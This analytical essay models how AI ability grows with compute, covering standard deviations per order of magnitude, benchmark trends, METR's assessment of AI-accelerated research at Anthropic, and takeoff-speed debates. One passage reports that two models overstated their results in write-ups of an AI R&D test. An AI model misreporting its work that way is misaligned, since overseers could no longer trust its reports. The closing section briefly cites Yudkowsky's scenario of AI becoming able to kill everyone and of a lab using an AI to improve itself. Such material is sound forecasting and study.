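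### Standard deviations and ranks

Greenblatt also considered a version in which each tenfold increase in compute improves an AI's rank within a profession 20-fold. An AI as good as the world's 2,000th-best software engineer would become as good as the 100th-best. An AI as good as the best would become as good as the best engineer among the populations of 20 Earths. The rule is meant only for AIs that rank in the top quarter of a profession or are better than every human in it.

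Let n be the number of OOMs gained. In the rank version, the share of people who are better than the AI shrinks by the same factor each time:

share = (starting share) × 20^(−n).

In the SD version, an AI that starts z SDs above the median moves to z + 1.2n, and the share is whatever part of the bell curve lies beyond that point. Far from the middle, this part shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2), so each OOM divides it by more than the last one did. At about 1.5 SDs above the median, the next OOM divides it by about 20, and the two versions agree. Starting both from there gives:

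| OOMs gained | SDs above the median | SD version: best of | Rank version: best of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 15 people | 15 people |
| 1 | 2.7 | 290 | 300 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 21,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 5.9 million | 120,000 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.7 billion | 2.4 million |
| 5 | 7.5 | 31 trillion | 48 million |

In a profession of 2 million people, the AI overtakes everyone after just under 3 orders of magnitude of compute growth in the standard deviation version and just under 4 in the rank version. After that, the two versions have almost nothing in common.

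Greenblatt prefers SDs overall but thinks ranks may work better near the top of the human range, because AI has historically taken longer to pass through that range than the SD version predicts. Above that range, the rank version seems to predict progress that is too slow. In Greenblatt's example, a Go program trained today on 10²⁵ FLOP might be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where AI first beat the best human, and Greenblatt expects that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank version, the program would be the best of only 8,000 Earths at 3 OOMs, but the best of 26 billion at 8 OOMs. The example therefore counts against ranks only if the true distance is less than about 7 OOMs, or if no number of Earths would produce a player who could match the program.

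The SD version is also questionable above the human range, because it assumes that whatever makes some people better than others can keep increasing beyond its limit in human brains. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably runs out 7 to 9 SDs above the median, but the AI in the 6-OOM scenario ends up at 11, a level no person has ever reached.

### The evidence for 1.2

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took exams whose human score distributions are known. Greenblatt converted their percentiles into SDs and found that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain is 1.2 SDs, and GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so the rate is 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. But most people who take these exams are students, and skill at exams is a poor measure of skill at a job, especially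 for a model trained on many exam questions.

The second comparison uses Codeforces, a website for programming contests with ratings like those in chess. OpenAI published its models' results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The last two columns convert the percentiles into SDs:

| Model | Rating | Percentile | SDs from the median | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
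| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | −1.2 | |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th | 2.9 | 1.7 |

OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks o1 probably used about ten times as much as o1-preview. Greenblatt puts the gain from each step at about 1 SD, though the two gains average 1.3 SD.

But the tenfold increases were in reinforcement learning (RL), which was then a small part of training. If o3 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and each earlier model used a tenth as much RL compute as the next, total training compute would only have doubled between o1-preview and o3, and the rate would be nearly 9 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt replies that RL drives most of the improvement on this kind of task, so RL compute is the right thing to count. That is reasonable for programming contests, where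 a computer can check every answer, but it makes the result hard to apply to most professions.

These ratings can also rise without extra training. OpenAI gave a version of o1 additional coding practice, then raised its rating from 1807 to 2214 by generating many solutions and using a better method of choosing among them. That moved it from the 93rd percentile to the 98th, a gain of 0.6 SD.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three science and mathematics tests. If the same were true of programming, the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 would have taken one OOM, a rate of about 2.5 SDs per OOM. The same family of models therefore supports a rate of 1, 2.5 or 9 SDs per OOM, depending on how one counts the compute.

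Greenblatt's higher estimates come from brains and Go. A person whose brain is one SD (12%) larger than average has an IQ about 0.3 SD higher. A brain ten times larger would be 20 SDs larger, which would add 6 SDs of IQ. But training a model ten times as big normally takes about 100 times the compute, so the gain is 3 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. Other assumptions about how the number of synapses grows with brain size give between 2 and 6 SDs. This extrapolates from a weak correlation among people whose brains differ by 10% or 20% to a brain ten times the normal size, as does Davidson's brain argument for a small effective FLOP gap. The correlation also may not be causal, since aging both shrinks brains and lowers IQ.

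Between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, improved from a rating of about 2400 to about 4000. That took it from around the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts this as a gain of 1.9 standard deviations (SDs) for a bit less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per tenfold increase. The low end of the estimate is 2 SDs, partly because comparing two points in one run can make progress look faster than it is.

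Thompson and colleagues' slope for Go programs since 1990 is 246 points per OOM. If 1,600 points are worth 1.9 SDs, that implies only 0.3 SD per OOM, a much lower estimate. AlphaGo Zero gained 1,600 points from less than half an OOM, which is about 15 times as steep. Its slope comes from one program's fastest day of learning, while Thompson and colleagues' covers three decades of Go software, and neither is obviously the better guide to AI in general.

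The evidence from language models therefore suggests a gain of about 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute, and the brain and Go comparisons lead Greenblatt to a higher figure. Greenblatt has since given another reason for going higher. The estimate applies to a world where AI has already automated AI research, and in that world the returns to compute have probably turned out to be high. Greenblatt thinks the rate for today's models is probably substantially lower.

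### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models allow a rough check. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports a Codeforces rating of 3455, 731 points above the early version of o3. Between o1 and o3, one SD equaled about 640 points, so the gain is about 1.1 SDs. The results are a year apart, so with compute growing 1.2 OOMs a year, the gain is close to 1 SD per OOM.

The agreement may be partly luck. Google hasn't published the model's training compute, and the two companies ran different tests. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), the model had one attempt at each of 222 problems from 2025 contests, with the easier ones left out. OpenAI simulated whole contests from late 2023 and 2024. The conversion from rating points to SDs is also mostly guesswork at ratings so far above those of most human competitors.

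A test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, compares models with expert virologists on practical questions about laboratory work, with each expert answering questions in their own specialty. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, reached the 61st percentile. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists in April 2025. The gain is 1.3 standard deviations in 14 months, or about 0.9 per tenfold increase in compute, assuming compute grew at its usual rate.

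The test can't extend this trend. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every expert who had taken the test. It scored 52.0%, against 43.8% for o3, so it could still answer many more questions correctly but couldn't rank any higher among the experts. The same thing will happen in one field after another, just where the SD and rank versions start to disagree.

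The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on human scores. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, and that the relationship has been close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. At that rate, the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 equals the gain from a little over one OOM. The straight line is good evidence that each OOM adds about as much ability as the last, which must be true for Greenblatt's rule to work at all. But we can't tell from it how many SDs 15 points represent.

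The rate is much lower when measured by time saved on paid work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* reports an experiment in which workers with access to AI earned 81% more per minute than workers without it, but each additional year of model progress cut the time a task took by only about 8%. At 1.2 OOMs a year, that is about 7% per OOM. The workers still had to read, check and hand in the work, which limits how much a better model can speed it up. AI's ability could therefore rise by an SD a year even if task times fell by only 8%.

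### When the gain comes from chips

Greenblatt's estimate concerns better algorithms. An OOM that comes from more chips has different effects, because larger training runs produce larger models.

Under the scaling rule from Hoffmann and colleagues, a training run with ten times the compute produces a model about 3.2 times as big, trained on about 3.2 times as much data. Each copy needs about 3.2 times as much compute to run. If the developer has ten times as many chips overall, it can run about three times as many copies as before, which happens to match Greenblatt's figure. If only the training run grows, it can run about a third as many as before. The extra speed probably disappears too, since bigger models tend to be slower on the same kind of chip.

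Adding chips alone currently does little to increase the number of copies that can run. Frontier training runs are growing 5× a year, so models scaled by this rule would get about 2.2 times bigger every year. The world's compute stock grew 2.6× in the latest year, enough to run only about 1.2 times as many copies of the bigger models. Almost any large increase in the number of frontier AI workers would have to come from algorithms that make models need less compute to run.

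The effect on ability itself may be slightly larger. Greenblatt guesses that researchers who put all their algorithmic gains into ability, ignoring cost and speed, would get 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, and a bigger training run puts its gains into ability in roughly the same way. There is no separate estimate for chips, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute and algorithms may not be interchangeable. But in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt forecast that training compute would increase substantially in 2026, probably mostly for pretraining, and that the returns would be large.

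### What faster compute growth would add

Suppose 1.2 SDs per OOM applies to chips and algorithms alike. If training compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithms improve by a factor a, then

yearly gain in SDs = 1.2 × (log₁₀ c + log₁₀ a).

One simple assumption is that a, the rate of algorithmic progress, stays at 3× a year whatever happens to compute. Another is that it rises and falls in proportion to compute growth, with both measured in OOMs, as in the model from Whitfill and colleagues. In that case, if compute growth rose from 5× to 100× a year, which is 2.9 times as many OOMs, algorithmic progress would rise from 3× to 23× a year.

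| Yearly growth in training compute | SDs a year, algorithms fixed at 3× | SDs a year, algorithms in proportion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5× (growth of chip sales) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 5× (current trend) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 100× | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Raising compute growth from 5× to 100× a year multiplies the yearly factor by 20, but AI ability improves only two to three times as fast because it depends on the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of 100 is about 2.9 times the logarithm of 5, so ability improves almost three times as fast if algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion. If algorithmic progress, which supplies two fifths of today's growth in ability, continues at its current rate, ability improves about twice as fast. For ability to improve 20 times as fast, compute would have to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁴ in a year, even if algorithmic progress sped up in proportion.

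The first year of a sudden boom would probably fall between the two columns, since researchers need time to turn extra experiments into better algorithms. Both columns leave out any help from AI systems that do research.

The 3× figure for algorithms is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, but describes them as unreliable. If algorithms improved at a fixed 10× a year, the annual gain in ability would be 2.0 SDs on the current compute trend and 3.6 SDs with compute growth of 100×. Faster algorithmic progress therefore means more ability every year but makes a compute boom matter less, since the boom would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.8.

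### If the exchange rate is 0.5 or 3

The evidence from Go alone ranges from 0.3 to 4 SDs per OOM, so 0.5 and 3 are both worth considering. The last two columns show how long AI would take to improve by 5 SDs, which is about the distance from the median to the best person in a profession of 2 million. Where there are two numbers, the first assumes that algorithms improve in proportion to compute, and the second assumes that they stay fixed.

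| SDs per OOM | SDs a year at 5× | SDs a year at 100× | Years to gain 5 SDs at 5× | Years at 100× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 or 1.2 | 8.5 | 3.0 or 4.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.0 or 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 or 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 10.1 or 7.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 or 0.7 |

A compute boom makes progress two to three times as fast in every row, regardless of how much ability each tenfold increase in compute adds. But progress is six times as fast in the bottom row as in the top row, a bigger difference than between 5× and 100× compute growth. If a tenfold increase adds only 0.5 SD, hundredfold annual growth in training compute produces about as much ability per year as today's trend does at Greenblatt's rate.

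At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude of compute, Davidson's gap of 4 orders of magnitude comes to 4.8 standard deviations, nearly the whole distance from the median professional to the best. The match is weak, though, because Greenblatt's scale measures how well AI does one kind of work, while Davidson's gap concerns how many kinds it can do.

Some definitions of superintelligence are more demanding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines a superintelligent AI as one that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If that gap is 5 SDs, the AI has to be 10 SDs better than the best humans. At Greenblatt's rate, getting there from the best human level takes about 8 OOMs, or seven years on the current trend. If compute grows 100× a year, it takes 2.5 to 3.4 years.

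How much those SDs matter depends on the field. Greenblatt notes that the best research scientists at AI companies achieve far more than typical ones with the same compute, so the returns to talent in that field are still high at the top of the human range. Those returns could fall off just above that range, and in other fields being 6 SDs better than the best person might not help much.

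## What the speed-up since 2024 shows

If AI ability depends on compute in a fixed way, ability can improve faster only when compute grows faster. From 2024 to 2026, as far as outsiders can tell, the compute used for the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but scores on most of the main measures of ability began to rise about twice as fast as before.

### More points for each tenfold increase

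Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the ECI has risen 14 points a year since then. The best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, gained 6 points a year. Each rate is the slope of a line fitted to the models that set a record on release, 13 of them reasoning models and 10 not. Training compute grew 0.70 OOM a year throughout, so the best score rose about 9 points per OOM before reasoning models arrived and about 20 afterward.

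The lower figure is odd. Cunningham and colleagues put the effect of training compute at about 15 points per OOM, so compute alone should have added 10 or 11 points a year even if algorithms had stood still. A likely reason is that the highest-scoring models didn't come from the largest training runs. Epoch AI has compute estimates for a few of them:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Points per OOM since GPT-4 |
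| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 | 35 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 48 |

Grok 4 scored about as expected from its compute. GPT-5 beat it by 3 points with roughly an eighth of the compute. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is rough, ranging from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but even the top of that range gives 24 points per order of magnitude of compute. So OpenAI's best model improved a great deal over 29 months while its training compute grew perhaps threefold, far below the trend for the largest runs. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled each year over the same period, and much of it went to experiments.

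Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each predicted later models' results. Three measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit for these was two separate straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast, though some steadily steepening curves did nearly as well. Two straight lines suggest a single change of method, whereas a feedback loop would produce a steadily steepening curve.

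The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't aimed their recent training at that kind of work, which may explain the result. The other three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML's lack of acceleration may also reflect limited data, since it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

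### Time horizons and proportionality

METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019, has doubled about every four months since 2024. Individual models show the change. GPT-4 could do tasks of about 5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tasks of 19 minutes in June 2024, a doubling every eight and a half months. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon rose from 39 minutes to 289, a doubling every 3.9 months. (The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over 20.)

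A seven-month doubling time is growth of 0.52 OOM a year, or 0.74 times the growth rate of training compute. A four-month doubling time is 0.90 OOM a year, or 1.29 times the growth rate of training compute. If the ratio had stayed at 0.74, training compute would have had to grow about 17× a year to produce the newer trend. No data on chip sales, spending or data center capacity suggest growth near that rate.

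The simplest version of the proportional claim therefore fails, because its constant changed within two years. Whitfill and colleagues could keep the model by letting γ, the gain in time horizon from extra training compute, rise when developers adopt a better method. Slower compute growth would still slow progress as long as the method stayed the same. But to forecast the effect of a compute slowdown, they would then also need to forecast how often better methods appear, and the model has no equation for that.

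### A method that began with almost no compute

Growth in RL compute could explain the speed-up, because RL began as a tiny part of training, as Ord pointed out. If total training compute grows 5× a year and RL's share rises from 1% to 10% in one year, RL compute grows 50× that year. If the share rises to 50% the next year, RL compute grows another 25×. After that the share can at most double, so RL compute soon grows no faster than total training compute.

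Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, concludes that the acceleration may be temporary, because labs are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. Popst adds that ECI growth sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped the labs' researchers. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, which looked for a single break in the trend, found one in April 2024, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. That is too early for AI research assistants to have caused the change, in which the rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

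They could still have kept progress fast afterward. If RL used about as much compute as pretraining at xAI by July 2025, and at other leading labs soon after, its rising share should have stopped being a source of growth by about early 2026. The ECI trend had not clearly slowed by mid-August. Claude Fable 5 had held the record since June with 162.5 points, 2 points below the extrapolated line and only about 1 point above the bottom of its 90% interval. Ord expected an appreciable slowdown only in 2027 or later, so this doesn't contradict his forecast, but the trend has lasted long enough to ask what else is sustaining it.

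### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* has the most direct evidence on that question. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who quotes the assessment at length, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and RL, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

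Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports the same result in years, saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. Drawing also on evidence it can't publish, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

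METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. According to CNA, METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls the number uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace. If the 80% is a share of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

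METR did not expect this result. It writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling compute. Some other input would probably have to grow a great deal. AI labor seems to be that input. Most of it is assistance to human researchers. Rodriguez, host of a podcast episode on the assessment, quotes a researcher who said Anthropic now finds promising directions because people can try ten ideas with Claude and see which work. By Anthropic's count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human supervision, compared with almost none early in the year.

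Staff believe the effect on their own work is much larger. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the strongest internal model said it made them 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these polls very little weight, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the company.

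The assessment covers only one company, which is probably not typical. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind.

It also measures progress on well-specified tasks, and messier work may be improving at a different rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its own research work. In that data, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's benchmark predicted. But benchmarks can also understate progress. Rodriguez points out that AI's scores in mathematics haven't sped up much, even as AI has begun solving Millennium Prize problems.

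Secrecy is the hardest limit to get around. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders can partly check the 1.9 figure against public benchmark scores, but they have to take the 80% figure on trust.

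### Was Claude Mythos Preview just a bigger model?

Much of the argument over Anthropic's scores concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. The system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend on the AECI. That trend rose 13.6 points a year, so the gap equals about five months of extra progress.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the whole gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.9 doublings of METR's time horizon, which would raise it from 12 hours to 87. METR later measured only about 16 hours for Mythos Preview, but the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks at the 50% success rate, so the test could hardly have registered 87 hours. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's graph covers only software work, that 50% is a low bar, and that Mythos Preview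 was close to trend on the broader ECI.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered five possible explanations for the jump: chance, Anthropic catching up, an unusually large training run, AI having learned general skills for long tasks, and AI starting to speed up research. He thought the first three were the most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times the size.

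That would be more than enough to explain the jump. Training a model five times as big takes five times the compute on the same amount of data, or 25 times if the data also grow fivefold. At 15 points per OOM, only 2.4 times the trend level of compute would account for all 5.8 points. This calculation treats a point on Anthropic's index as equal to a point on Epoch AI's, which may be wrong. High prices can also reflect scarce chips as well as large models. But the score of Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, supports the same conclusion. It was only 1 point above the old trend, and if AI had already made all of Anthropic's research much faster, this cheaper model should have gained more than that.

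Ord has raised this objection against METR's main result. He argues, according to Rodriguez, that larger training runs usually bring a one-time jump, and that after allowing for it Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Opus models gained 12.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, then 17.7 points a year up to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. That is also 1.4 times as fast, though Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, and Opus 5 may be larger than the earlier ones.

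Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic left unredacted. He may be right, but outsiders can't evaluate the redacted evidence. The later models provide better evidence against Ord's argument. Anthropic finished training three more unreleased models between July and October. When METR added data from new unreleased models, its estimate was 1.9, compared with 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. If Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump followed by a return to the old pace, later models should have lowered the estimate.

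### Catching up with the frontier

Anthropic could also have sped up without the frontier moving any faster. Its best public score on the ECI rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best public model at the end of September 2025. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 held the record with a score nearly 16 points higher than Sonnet 4.5's. That is a rate of 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. But 3 of those points only made up Sonnet 4.5's deficit to OpenAI's GPT-5. No public Claude model beat Fable 5 in the next two months, so measuring to mid-August lowers the ratio to 1.4.

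Over the same period, the public frontier as a whole stayed close to its trend of 14 points a year. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past models. It suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. METR also says it might be overestimating the acceleration, and one possible reason it gives is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

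Public scores alone are good evidence that Anthropic is progressing about 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as it was. They don't show that the frontier accelerated a second time, after the acceleration that came with reasoning models. Any case for that would have to rely on the unreleased models.

### How much faster algorithms would have to improve

If training compute grew no faster than before, algorithms must account for the entire speed-up, even though they previously supplied only two fifths of progress. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 1.18 OOMs of effective compute a year, with 0.70 from training compute and 0.48 from algorithms. Progress 1.9 times as fast is 2.23 OOMs a year. Subtracting the same 0.70 leaves 1.53 for algorithms, so they would have to improve 34× a year instead of 3×.

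The last column below estimates how much more productive researchers would need to be. The estimates use a weight of two thirds for labor in research, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the 2/3 power of research labor.

| Overall speed-up | Algorithmic progress a year | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Researcher productivity needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
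| 1.3× | 7× | 1.7× | 2.3× |
| 1.4× | 9× | 2.0× | 2.8× |
| 1.9× | 34× | 3.2× | 5.8× |
| 2.8× | 390× | 5.4× | 13× |

In July, METR (2026) estimated the productivity gain implied by an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, a simple model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or 2.8×. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the gain is 2.3× to 2.7×. Those figures match the first two rows, while the 12× gain reported in the Slack polls is close to the last row. METR's central estimate therefore holds only if researchers are more productive than their code output implies but much less productive than they say they are. The estimates based on code could be too high, since AI tends to write longer code, or too low, since they leave out any help AI gives with other work.

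Anthropic used to think the effect on overall progress would be much weaker. When its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that the real gain was well below fourfold, and that a 40-fold speed-up of labor would do much more than double the pace of progress. On the assumptions in the table, a doubling takes a gain of about 6×.

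Controlled experiments might have narrowed this range, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, but many declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers the most, so the trial likely understates the speed-up.

### Steady growth in compute is still growth

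If Anthropic's training runs had stopped growing in October 2025, the 0.70 OOMs a year that come directly from compute would have disappeared. In the 1.9× case, the remaining 1.53 OOMs a year from algorithms would still be 1.3 times Anthropic's old pace. In the 1.4× case, progress would be about a fifth slower than before. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that algorithms would improve just as fast without more experiment compute. The CES ceiling would start to matter under such a freeze, but the evidence since 2024 can't show how high it is because compute kept growing throughout that period.

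The pace could also double without AI doing any of the research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about 4× a year, so under this rule its pace of progress would double every year even if compute growth stayed the same. METR ruled out faster scaling of training compute, but not the effect of having more compute. However, the record counts against the square-root rule. Under that rule, progress would have sped up throughout 2024 and 2025, but a straight line fits the ECI scores of reasoning models well over that period.

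AI assistants need chips as well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, AI agents at OpenAI's research organization log 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labor. In June 2026 the agents' effort was still below the humans'. Researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at customer prices. Todd put the rent of an H100 at about $2 an hour, so $7,000 would rent about 146 of them around the clock for a single researcher. The true number is smaller because customer prices include a profit margin.

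This inference compute isn't counted in any model's training compute. A lab that moves chips from customers to its own agents can speed up its research while its training runs and its total stock of chips grow at the usual rate. Like RL's rising share, this speed-up can continue only until the lab has no more chips to move. METR saw no evidence that training compute, experiment compute, data or algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it said that its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation and that it wasn't confident in the current one.

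### Research without human help

To replace compute on the scale that a software intelligence explosion needs, AIs will have to find new methods as well as help people test them. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

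This is compatible with METR's finding that AI at Anthropic mostly assists and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. A researcher who has good ideas can test ten of them in the time one used to take, even if the AI would rarely have thought of the best one. But if people still have to supply the ideas and catch the overstated results, their time will limit how far the speed-up can go as everything else gets faster. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has three internal models better than any the public has seen, and those might have recovered more of the human method's gain.

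## The view that an AI-accelerated economy would drive compute growth

At Anthropic, AI appears to have sped up research while training compute kept growing at its usual pace. Much faster compute growth would require more spending on chips, and one view is that the money would come from an economy that AI had already enlarged. On this view, a surge in compute would mostly be an effect of AI's economic impact and would come too late to have started the takeoff.

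### How fast the economy would have to grow

Whatever people spend on compute is some share of GWP, and each dollar buys some number of FLOP. In yearly factors,

growth of compute = growth of GWP × growth of the share spent on compute × growth of FLOP per dollar.

If the share of GWP spent on compute stays fixed and chips keep improving 1.49× a year, GWP would have to grow 5/1.49, or about 3.4×, every year for compute to grow 5× a year. That means doubling every seven months. Even for compute to grow 2.5× a year, the slower rate of chip sales, GWP would have to grow 68% a year.

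World output has been growing about 3% a year. If developers spent a fixed share of it on their biggest training runs, compute could grow only 1.5× a year, nearly all of it from better chips. Frontier training compute actually grows 0.70 OOM a year, of which output growth supplies about 0.01 and better chips 0.17. The rest, about 0.5 OOM, comes from developers spending a larger share of world output on their biggest runs every year. Economic growth has therefore contributed almost nothing to the trend so far, but it could matter much more later because the share can't keep rising forever.

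### Weaker AI and the four-year doubling

In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and over an eight-year period before it first doubled in two. He called this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, about six times the present rate.

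Christiano reasons that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so it comes first, and that somewhat worse AI would have nearly as large an effect. Before AI can make the world economy grow 100% a year, there should be AI that can make it grow 50% a year, probably years earlier. He thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

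If Christiano is right, companies would earn large revenues from AI while it was still much worse than people at many tasks. Developers could spend those revenues on chips, and chipmakers could borrow against them to build factories. But economic growth alone wouldn't make compute grow unusually fast. If the share of output spent on chips stayed fixed and chips kept improving at today's rate, compute would grow 1.8× a year during a four-year doubling of output and 3× a year during a one-year doubling, both slower than the present trend in training compute.

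Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he expected world output to stay near its usual trend until AI suddenly became powerful enough to kill everyone. In his view, regulation and bureaucracy keep useful inventions from raising output. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, for example, so AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. He also thinks a small technical advance can carry AI over a threshold. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, wasn't accurate enough to replace other methods, but AlphaFold 2 was.

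Yudkowsky's reply also implies that the money for more compute could come from a single company's decision to scale up a promising AI, rather than from growth in the wider economy. A slightly worse AI might not produce the exciting result that persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up. In one of his scenarios, a lab uses an AI internally to build a better version of that AI, and the results excite the lab enough that it gives the project ten times as much computing time.

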